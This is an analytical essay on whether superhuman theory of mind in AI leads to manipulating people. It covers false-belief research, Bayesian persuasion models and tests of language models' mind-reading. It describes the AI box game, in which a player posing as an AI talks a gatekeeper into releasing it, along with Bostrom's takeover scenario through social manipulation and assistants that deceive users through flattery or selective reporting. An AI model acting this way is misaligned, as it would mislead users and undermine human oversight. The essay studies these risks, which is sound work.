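# Superhuman mind-reading in AI and the manipulation of people

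## The argument that better mind-reading leads to manipulation

In psychology, mind-reading is the everyday skill of judging what other people believe, want and intend from what they say and do. Superhuman mind-reading in artificial intelligence (AI) would be this skill at a level no person reaches. Some researchers and heads of AI companies fear that a system with this skill could manipulate people (roughly, bypass their reasoning instead of informing it), and that it could influence more people, and influence them more deeply, than any human can. This fear conflates three separate questions: how well AI systems model people's minds, how well they change them, and whether they do so against people's interests. A system might be good at modelling minds but poor at changing them, or good at both but harmless.

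### Theory of mind

The technical name for mind-reading is theory of mind. In a paper on chimpanzees, Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming that these states exist lets one predict behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a person in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution (such as stepping onto a box), and left the room while she chose. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came from one problem, in which the person had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices to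 mean that she thought the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They acknowledged that this experiment could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence of events or choosing what she would have done herself. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

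Tests of false belief show whether someone can track what another person believes, and not only what is true. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who considers only where the marble is will say the box. To answer "the basket", the child has to attribute to Sally a belief that the child knows is false. Children can do this by about age four, according to Leslie (1994). Deliberate deceit requires the same ability, because nobody can try to create a false belief without some understanding that beliefs and facts can differ.

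Psychologists grade such thoughts by order, the number of mental states nested inside them, not counting the observer's own. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first order. Gross's *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism* gives a second-order example, in which Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Premack and Woodruff's paper gives a third-order one, "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win." They added that people grow uncomfortable at about four steps, a limit that a computer need not share.

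The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It learns from a huge amount of writing to predict the next piece of text, and it produces answers by repeating such predictions. In training on human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answer people preferred more likely. Neither procedure is designed to teach mind-reading. But human writing is full of people guessing at each other's thoughts, and Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, suggests that a model that learns to predict such text might also learn to represent mental states. A model continuing a story about Sally will do better if it internally tracks what Sally saw. Human feedback also pushes the model toward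 writing whatever people like to read.

### How the worry took shape

The worry is older than language models. In the early 2000s a common proposal for making advanced AI safe was to keep it in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its makers, until they were convinced that they could trust it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a mind well beyond the human level would talk its keepers into releasing it. To people who could not imagine this happening to them he offered a game. Yudkowsky played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper, in a private text chat of at least two hours. The AI player won only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily let it out, and the rules barred real bribes and real threats. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could otherwise resist by any means, flat refusal included. A gatekeeper who held out would collect $10 in the first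 game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, that July. (Yudkowsky wrote most of the rules down only after the second game, though by his account he had kept to the AI's side of them in both.)

He won both. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games against people who had offered thousands of dollars as stakes. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. Other people have since played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports two wins and rewrites the original rules to fix their faults. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of giving in.

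If someone says that no words could ever persuade them, a single loss proves them wrong. The first two gatekeepers wrongly predicted that they would hold firm, which gives some reason to distrust such predictions. The games show little else, because both players promise never to reveal the conversation. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy is that readers of a transcript would tell themselves they would have answered differently, and he is probably right about that. But it also means outsiders can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. The AI player may have won through insight into that particular gatekeeper, which is what a claim about mind-reading needs, or through a good general argument, or just persistence. Yudkowsky has disclosed only that there was no special trick and that he did it "the hard way".

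There were also few players, and all of them volunteered. A gatekeeper in the game knows that no real AI will go free, so one who yields loses a few dollars and some pride. A real gatekeeper would have far more reason to resist, but would have to do so for months or years, against something cleverer than Yudkowsky. Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came in the three games with high stakes, but with so few games, that could easily be luck. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

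The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea part of a larger theory in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. A power counts as super only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. But the AI would not need to start with any social skill, because it could build the skill for itself if it were good enough at AI research.

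The computer scientist Ernest Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not control their lives.

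In Bostrom's scenario, AI gains the ability to manipulate people along with other superhuman abilities. By contrast, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, with "some very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. If he is right, people might not be on their guard against AI persuasion, because AI would still seem unremarkable in other respects.

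Two years later, in the podcast interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because he had found as a professor that people are "pretty hard to persuade". Burtell and Woodside had already warned in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that AI systems may persuade people even when nobody designed them to, and that ongoing relationships with users could make them better at it.

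Company heads still worry about AI persuasion. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people, possibly including himself, would succumb to "super persuasive super intelligences". In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) quotes the post and doubts that AI has yet shown such power outside experiments. But the paper also explains that the scenario is a classic one because an AI that cannot yet act in the world could get people to act for it.

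Most of these statements assume, without explaining why, that understanding people leads to manipulating them. Nguyen argues in a survey that people use theory of mind to deceive and exploit one another, so better theory of mind in language models could make deception more targeted, in anything from fraud to systems that mislead the people testing them. It could also help a model, or the company behind it, to encourage emotional attachment and exploit psychological weaknesses.

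A recent and fuller case for concern comes from the research organisation Forethought. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published in December, makes five claims:

- AI's persuasive ability is already well within the human range.
- It can go well past the best human level, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
- Many of the likeliest ways for AI to seize control, and many of those that could come soonest, depend heavily on superhuman manipulation.
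- It could be catastrophic without any takeover, by spreading false beliefs while people are trying to manage the arrival of superhuman AI, or by fixing in place preferences that people would have dropped on better reflection.
- People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch sets a far lower bar for "superhuman" than Bostrom does. An AI would only have to be meaningfully better than the best people on several important dimensions, for instance substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The definition doesn't require anything like hypnosis to be possible. Most of the article predates a November 2026 report by the evaluator METR on how fast AI is accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic, and Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. This change is in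 tension with Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion will arrive early.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the worry comes to this:

1. AI can come to model people better than people do.
2. Better modelling of people gives more power to change what they believe and do.
3. People's ability to notice and resist that power does not rise with it.
4. Copies of one system can address very many people at once.
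5. Some systems, or those who direct them, will use the power against the people they address.

Conclusion: people could no longer rely on their own judgement of what an AI tells them.

A small calculation with invented numbers makes the conclusion more exact. Suppose that Maria, who has inherited some money, comes to believe 80 of every 100 true claims that human sellers make to her about investments, and 20 of every 100 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true, once she finds herself convinced, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

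P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false) = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

Her sense of being convinced is decent evidence that a claim is true. But if a machine can convince her of 95 claims in 100 whether they are true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her being convinced doesn't change the odds that a claim is true.

The argument needs all five premises to reach its conclusion. Suppose Maria asks her bank's AI assistant where to invest her inheritance, and the bank earns most from a fund with high fees. If the assistant reads her no better than a human adviser would, she can rely on the habits she already has for dealing with salespeople. The assistant might still persuade her by overwhelming her with facts, but mind-reading would have little to do with that.

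Understanding someone may also give an AI no way to influence them. The assistant could work out that Maria dreads ending up poor, as her mother did, and still find nothing to say that sways her. Davis's elephant example and Cowen's experience as a professor both count against assuming that an AI that can model people can also influence them.

The outcome also depends on how well Maria can resist. If a second AI, working for her, checks everything the bank's assistant tells her about fees, her defences improve along with the attack and she may be no worse off than before. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that even without such help, evolution should have made people hard to talk into important actions in short exchanges with parties they do not trust. That is plausible for strangers, but *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people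 will usually have good reason to believe a capable AI. Their resistance then depends on whether they notice that something is off and care enough to pursue it. If the assistant has been right about Maria's taxes for three years, an inherited wariness of strangers will not help her much.

The conclusion about people in general depends on the premise that many copies of an assistant can run at once, though a narrower conclusion about a single gatekeeper, as in Yudkowsky's game, does not. An assistant that could hold only one conversation at a time could still swindle Maria, but her neighbours could warn her or learn from what happened to her. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that human persuaders are limited by the hours they can spend with each person. An assistant with many copies doesn't have this limit. Maria's neighbours would also be less able to give her an independent second opinion,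 because those who consult the same model will pass on the same advice.

Even if all of this holds, Maria may come out ahead. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them true evidence of it, and that AI could become superhumanly persuasive this way alone. An assistant that understood Maria perfectly might point her to a cheap fund, show her the figures and take a small fee, and she would be right to follow its advice. She loses only if the bank puts its margin above her interest or the assistant has aims of its own that conflict with hers. Altman's accidental case fits neither description, since nobody in it is using the power for anything. Linch includes such cases by counting as persuasion any influence that comes from how a system was shaped, such as a trained habit of flattery,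 even if the system has no plan in the conversation itself. It seems sensible to read the last premise that broadly.

That premise is only about "some" systems, but that may be enough to cause a problem. If Maria cannot tell which assistants would mislead her, she has to trust the honest ones less too.

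## Persuasion, manipulation and deception told apart

Suppose the bank's assistant gets Maria to buy the high-fee fund. If it gave her good reasons, it persuaded her. If it used her fear of ending up poor to sway her, many people would say it manipulated her. If it left her with a false idea of the fees, many would say it deceived her. Other cases are less clear, and two researchers with different definitions can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the AI did anything wrong.

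"Persuasion" has a broad and a narrow sense. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that the broad sense covers almost any way of changing someone's mind, including threatening them with a gun. In the narrow sense, persuasion means giving people reasons that they can reflect on and evaluate. Susser and colleagues prefer the narrow sense, as does Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, who adds that people must be free to reject the reasons. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses the broad sense and explicitly includes deception.

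Coercion is the easiest of the related ideas to distinguish from manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work later in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so the team would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can still say no. Threatening to fire them would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option. A coerced person still understands what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in, but Susser and colleagues think manipulation takes this understanding away.

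### Accounts of manipulation

On their account, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of her until she gives in. This isn't manipulation, because she knew what they were doing and made the choice herself. Other friends, who know that she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. These friends have manipulated her because she wasn't aware of their influence, even though she agrees that she shouldn't drink.

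In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three philosophers add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. AI researchers still build on the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them.

Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Robert Noggle discusses it in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026). A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative. The same goes for guilt trips and peer pressure.

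Other accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would bypass it completely if it worked as well as people imagine, but few real tactics do. Noggle lists ten ways a man might try to change a woman's mind, such as charming her, making her feel guilty or exaggerating the advantages of his plan, and in every case she is still thinking. Extending the definition to any non-rational influence makes it too broad. Dressing up for a job interview would then be manipulation, since one good suit is little evidence of what a person is usually like.

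Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation corrupts reasoning instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators use our ability to respond to reasons in order to make us respond badly. This is plausible but hard to apply until someone specifies which reasons count, such as the ones Tonya thinks she has or the ones she really has.

Noggle once defended the view that manipulation is trickery. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, such as true beliefs and emotions that fit the situation. Iago does this to Othello by giving him unwarranted suspicions. But emotional blackmail need not involve a trick. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants, he may be telling the truth.

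One account treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. It covers emotional blackmail, as when a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The account leaves out Iago, who plants a handkerchief for Othello to misinterpret but puts no pressure on him, though most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle now proposes that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible and thinks that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clear cases. Cohen's view seems right to me about how people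 use the word, but the disagreement matters less for mind-reading than it may seem. An assistant that knew how much Maria dreads poverty could slip an appeal to that dread into neutral-looking advice, heighten the dread with false forecasts, or openly harp on it every day until she gave in.

### Deception and intention

Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation can also work without false beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024)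 also lists deception among the mechanisms of manipulation, but describes it as successfully claiming that false things are true or that true things are false, which, read literally, excludes the plane example.

The traditional definition of deception is hard to apply to a language model. It requires the model to aim to produce a belief it regards as false, and researchers disagree about whether models have aims or beliefs at all. Training adjusts a model toward outputs that scored well but leaves no record of what any output was for. Carroll and colleagues describe a formal definition of intent by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better than the action it took, given its picture of the world and its ranking of outcomes. A language model has no separate ranking of outcomes that anyone can look up. Behaviour can still give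 clues. For example, an assistant that switches to frightening a user when flattery stops working appears to be planning.

One also cannot always rely on the intentions of the people behind the model. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, imagines a political campaign that uses a model to write personal messages to voters. Some of the messages may mislead them without anyone on the campaign knowing. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the same difficulty for accounts of manipulation as trickery, and suggests that unintended manipulation could be a much greater threat than deliberate misuse.

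Manipulation might require something weaker than intent. Marcia Baron, whose work Noggle discusses, thinks it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. By this standard, a firm that trains an assistant to keep people talking, and never checks how it does so, would be responsible for any manipulation that results.

Other researchers define deception by its function. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A 2025 survey with the same main title draws on the study of animal signals and requires that the false belief benefit the system. Biologists can say that a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds without supposing that the fly intends anything. It is less clear what would count as a benefit to a language model, though a higher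 score in training is one candidate.

### Two tests for AI

Carroll and colleagues propose four marks by which to judge whether an AI system manipulates people:

- Incentive: changing people would raise the system's score in training. A video site's algorithm, for example, may do better if viewers' tastes become more predictable.
- Intent: the system reliably acts on the incentive, as if by reasoning or planning, and not by chance.
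- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the change leaves them worse off.

Carroll and colleagues find problems with each criterion for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and a model can pick up manipulative language from novels without any incentive to use it. Judging harm requires a baseline, which is hard to choose because people change anyway. A news feed that changes their beliefs may also simply be informing them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. But a parent who gives in to a child's nagging knows about the influence and doesn't agree to it, yet could have refused, so this doesn't seem to be coercion.

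Tarsney drops intent and covertness and looks only at the effect on the listener. He compares her beliefs and choices with those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information available to humanity and enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from them. Suppose Maria gives the expensive fund a 50% chance of beating a cheap one, but would say 20% after a week with all the evidence. An assistant that moves her to 70% has deceived her, even if every sentence was true and nobody intended to mislead her.

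Tarsney compares a person's beliefs with that person's own considered view, rather than with the truth, because he doesn't want AI to be paternalistic. A standard based only on correct belief would let an AI hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people would rightly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney's test can also be run, at least in principle, by asking people what they think before they talk to the AI, afterwards, and again after long study. He admits that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model.

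Because Tarsney's test ignores intent, it counts honest mistakes as deception, such as when the assistant misreads a table and tells Maria the wrong fee. Tarsney accepts this because the danger to her is the same whether or not the assistant meant to deceive her. That is true of one conversation, but he also notes that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. Anyone trying to predict what an AI will do therefore has reason to care about its intent.

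### The honest prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a persuader who sways a perfectly rational listener without lying or hiding anything. In one example, a prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge minds convicting the innocent exactly as much as acquitting the guilty, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

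Take 100 defendants. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all, and with a perfect test she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with a worse test. He picks one that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. It flags 30 guilty people and, on average, 3/7 × 70 = 30 innocent ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(guilty | flagged) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

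That is just enough, so the judge convicts 60 people. She knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get as many convictions as he could.

No other test would get him more convictions. The judge's probabilities of guilt after any test must average 0.3, the probability she started with, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). She convicts only if the probability is at least 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging condition is the only limit Bayes' rule places on a persuader.

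The test doesn't help the judge decide more cases correctly. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent people. With it, she is still right about 70 people, because she convicts the 30 guilty and acquits 40 of the innocent, but she also convicts the other 30 innocent people.

If manipulation is hidden influence, the prosecutor has not manipulated the judge, since she knows both the test and his motive. He doesn't bypass her reason either, because the scheme works only if she reasons correctly. He doesn't trick her, since a flagged defendant really is guilty with probability 0.5, and he doesn't pressure her. She draws the right conclusion from the evidence she has, though one could argue that he corrupts her reasoning by choosing evidence that blurs the difference between guilt and innocence. Of Carroll and colleagues' four marks of manipulation, incentive and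 intent are present and covertness is absent. The fourth, harm, falls on the innocent defendants and not on the judge.

Tarsney's criterion gives a stranger answer if better evidence was available and the prosecutor chose not to collect it. The prosecutor's test still makes the judge's beliefs more accurate on average, so it isn't deceptive. It also changes her decision in 60 cases, 30 for the better and 30 for the worse, which puts it exactly on the line between manipulative and harmless.

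The prosecutor does need to know the judge's mind, because the figure of 3/7 depends on her starting belief and on how sure she has to be to convict. If she believed that only 20% of defendants were guilty, the same test would raise her belief to only about 37%, and she would acquit everyone. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best possible test, half of those convicted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. Knowing what someone believes is therefore useful to a persuader even when that person makes no mistakes in reasoning.

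With several listeners, honest evidence can leave all of them worse off on average. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, describe three voters and a policy that will benefit one of them by 1.1 and cost the other two 1 each. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner and so expects to lose 0.3, which means all three would vote no. A politician then runs an honest trial that reveals one of the losers. The other two voters now each have an even chance of being the winner, expect to gain 0.05, and vote yes. The policy always passes by two votes to one, and each voter loses 0.3 on average. Each vote is reasonable given what that voter knows, so looking at one voter at a time would miss the problem, which matters for an AI that talks to millions of people.

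These models are much simpler than real conversations. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* used the prosecutor example to discuss persuasive AI. A commenter objected that the model requires a list of all the possible states of the world, which nobody could produce in most cases.

### Harder cases

Real persuaders can usually choose what to report after they have seen the results. Suppose the expensive fund beat the market in three of the last ten years, and Maria's assistant mentions only those three. If she takes them to be typical, she will form a false belief about the fund. If she knew that the assistant reports every good year and no bad ones, she could work out that the other seven were bad. She is fooled because she doesn't know the assistant's rule, whereas the judge knows the prosecutor's. Hidden influence, trickery and Tarsney's test all lead to the same verdict here, and the assistant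 deceives Maria without saying anything false. Tarsney points out that people tolerate mild versions of this from human advertisers, partly because they have learned to allow for it and partly because advertisers are not much cleverer than they are. Both reasons may fail to apply to AI.

Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose users gave higher ratings to answers that praised their plans, and training on those ratings taught the assistant to praise everyone's. Now it tells Maria that her plan is shrewd. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the assistant may not be planning anything. Park and colleagues call such flattery a more complex case than strategic deception, in which a system has reasoned that deceiving someone will promote a goal. An account that requires intent would probably not count the flattery as deception. By Tarsney's test, whether the assistant deceived Maria depends on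 whether her plan was any good. That seems odd, since the assistant would have praised the plan either way, and the underlying fault is that its praise gives her no information about the plan's quality.

An assistant might instead give Maria accurate claims faster than she can check them. Simon reports that in experiments, models that put more facts into their answers were more persuasive. Nothing is hidden, and she could in principle check every claim, so on the hidden-influence account she has not been manipulated. But if she agrees because she is worn out, or because she assumes so many facts must support the conclusion, her reasoning has played little part. Tarsney's test handles this case well. We would give her a week to go through the claims and see whether she still agrees. If the claims were a fair sample of the evidence, she probably will.

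In the last case, the AI seems to be doing good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and that the effect was still there two months later, as Linch reports. If the AI gave true and representative evidence, and people could see that it was trying to change their minds, this is persuasion even in the narrow sense. If it hid that purpose, Susser and colleagues would have to call it manipulation, just like the articles about calories. Tarsney's test has a problem with a believer so committed that no amount of evidence and reflection would change his mind. He would still endorse the theory under semi-ideal conditions, so the test would count an AI that talked him out of it as deceiving him, even if everything it told him was true.

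### Working definitions

From here on, "persuasion" is used broadly to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether or not the means are fair. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people's opinions move and provide much less evidence about whether the means were fair. The narrow sense of "persuasion" covers only fair means, so using it for these results would assume the means were fair.

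Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. It can be open or hidden, and it doesn't require intent. This definition leaves some borderline cases, such as the prosecutor, but a sharper one would have to exclude either nagging or Iago. In doubtful cases, it can help to ask Tarsney's question of whether the person would stand by the belief or choice after seeing the relevant information and having time to think. Because of cases like the committed conspiracy theorist, the answer is better treated as evidence of manipulation than as its definition.

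Deception is causing false beliefs in someone in order to bring about some result, whether or not anyone makes a false statement. An AI can deceive without a conscious aim if it produces the false belief because doing so served the result, either in its planning or in its training. The flattering assistant therefore deceives Maria if her plan is bad, while the assistant that misread the fee table has only made a mistake. A corrected table fixes that mistake, but an assistant that earns high ratings by flattering people will keep doing it until someone changes what it is trained to do.

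## How well AI reads people

The argument starts from the premise that AI can come to model people better than people do. A system could do this in four ways, and it might be far ahead of people in one and behind them in another:

- More orders: it could follow longer chains of nested thoughts, such as what Maria believes the bank thinks she knows.
- Greater accuracy: it could judge more reliably what one particular person believes, wants or is hiding.
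- More people: it could model thousands of people at once.
- Better planning: it could use its picture of someone to work out what to ask and tell them so that they end up believing or doing a certain thing.

For the bank's assistant, accuracy and planning matter most. Being able to follow six nested thoughts would not help it sell Maria a fund if it wrongly concluded that she enjoys taking risks, and knowing that she dreads poverty would help only if it could work out what to say about it. AI can clearly read more people at once than a human can, since many copies of a system can run at the same time. It is less clear whether talking to a million other customers would make the assistant better at reading Maria.

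### Tests with stories

Researchers first tested language models with written versions of the false-belief stories that psychologists use with children. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the main results. For a 2024 paper by Kosinski, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of the time, solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a large collection of tests from earlier research. It matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. But those tests were already public, and GPT-4's training data probably included many of them. When Chen and colleagues wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

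Street and colleagues tested higher orders and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall on questions from the second order to the sixth, and better than adults at the sixth. Premack and Woodruff had put the point at which people grow uncomfortable at about four steps, so the model did seem to pass a human limit. But that limit may have more to do with memory than with social insight, because a person has to hold the whole chain of thoughts in mind, while a model can go back over the text at every step of its answer. Fraud and sales pitches also probably don't require sixth-order thinking.

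Critics replied that models do much worse when the stories are changed slightly. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, often still answered as if the label had misled her. Ullman concluded that whatever such models contain is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shapira and colleagues also found marked drops in accuracy after slight variations. According to Keller and Eisenmann, large models passed the standard second-order story, about what Anne thinks Sally thinks, but did not always pass reworded versions.

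Pi and colleagues (2025) examined the errors models made on Ullman's altered stories and traced many of them to a poor grasp of the physical world. A system trained only on text has no experience of seeing through a transparent bag, for example. When Pi and colleagues stated that the person in the story could see the bag's contents, many of the errors disappeared. On this account, the models could represent beliefs but failed to infer what the person could know. A user would get a wrong answer either way, but missing knowledge about bags is easier to fix than an inability to represent beliefs.

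Even a perfect score would leave doubt about what the model had understood. A system could pass the Sally test by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. These stories also only require the model to predict what a character will do. The character never reacts to the model, and the model never has to find anything out.

Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) tested models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI that anyone can download. The easiest questions asked what a character knew, harder ones asked about a character's psychological state, and the hardest asked what one character believed about another's mind, including cases where someone was hiding an inconvenient truth. Newer models understood the texts better,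 but their accuracy still fell as the questions about minds grew harder. Training models to follow instructions improved their general comprehension but tended to make them worse at the hard questions. This suggests that a model can get better at reading comprehension without getting better at theory of mind. The study is weaker evidence about the leading systems, because none of the models tested was the strongest of its day.

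### Games against an opponent

In a competitive game, a player has to act on a guess about an opponent who adapts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 251 people and several language models play two such games against computer programs. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while the employer, a program, chooses whether to inspect. The program took into account how its choices would affect what the employee expected.

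GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned about as much as people did in this game. The other three models earned less. All three did better when instructed to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, but only GPT-4.1 caught up with people, as its average rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points a round.

A higher score in a game like this is weaker evidence of mind-reading than it looks. The instruction plausibly helped GPT-4.1 read its opponent better, since its predictions were right more often than chance. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less often than chance. Across the groups, those that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so some of the gain may have come from being less repetitive.

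The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest did not model the player at all, the next tried to predict the player's moves, and the most advanced accounted for the player trying to predict it. Each player faced each program for 40 rounds. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of mentalising to the opponent and did better than people overall. This is the clearest sign among these studies that a model can use nested reasoning, not only answer questions about it. However, the conditions favoured the model. People had three seconds to choose, while GPT-5 could reason at length and its instructions included a record of all the moves so far. People might have done better with a written record and no time limit, but a real AI system would usually have those advantages over the people it talks to.

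Smaller models do much worse when they have to turn a belief about someone into behaviour. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested eleven models that process both images and text, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The models controlled two characters in a virtual space with two boxes, one of which held money. Over ten rounds, the character who knew where the money was had to guide the other to it or lead it astray, using speech, movement, gaze and facial expressions. Telling a model to consider what the other character believed did not reliably change its behaviour. Most models could not even produce movements and glances that pointed consistently one way, and the models playing the other character often failed to react to the signals they did get. The task was possible, because an earlier program that Yan had helped to build, with a hand-designed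 component for representing beliefs, succeeded in every condition. Because the eleven models were small, the study is weak evidence about what the leading systems could do, but it is a useful warning against inferring social skill from good answers about stories.

### Guessing what a person is hiding

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, has tried to measure how accurately a system reads a real person in conversation, which stories and games don't measure. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together two years of its experiments on AI influence, which had more than 80,000 participants in total.

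One AISI study used 5,060 conversations in which a target either hid or revealed a personal fact, and a human or AI guesser had to work out the truth. Because some targets were hiding the fact and others weren't, guessers had to judge whom to trust. Humans were right 53% of the time, the best standard model about 57%, and a specially trained model up to 74%.

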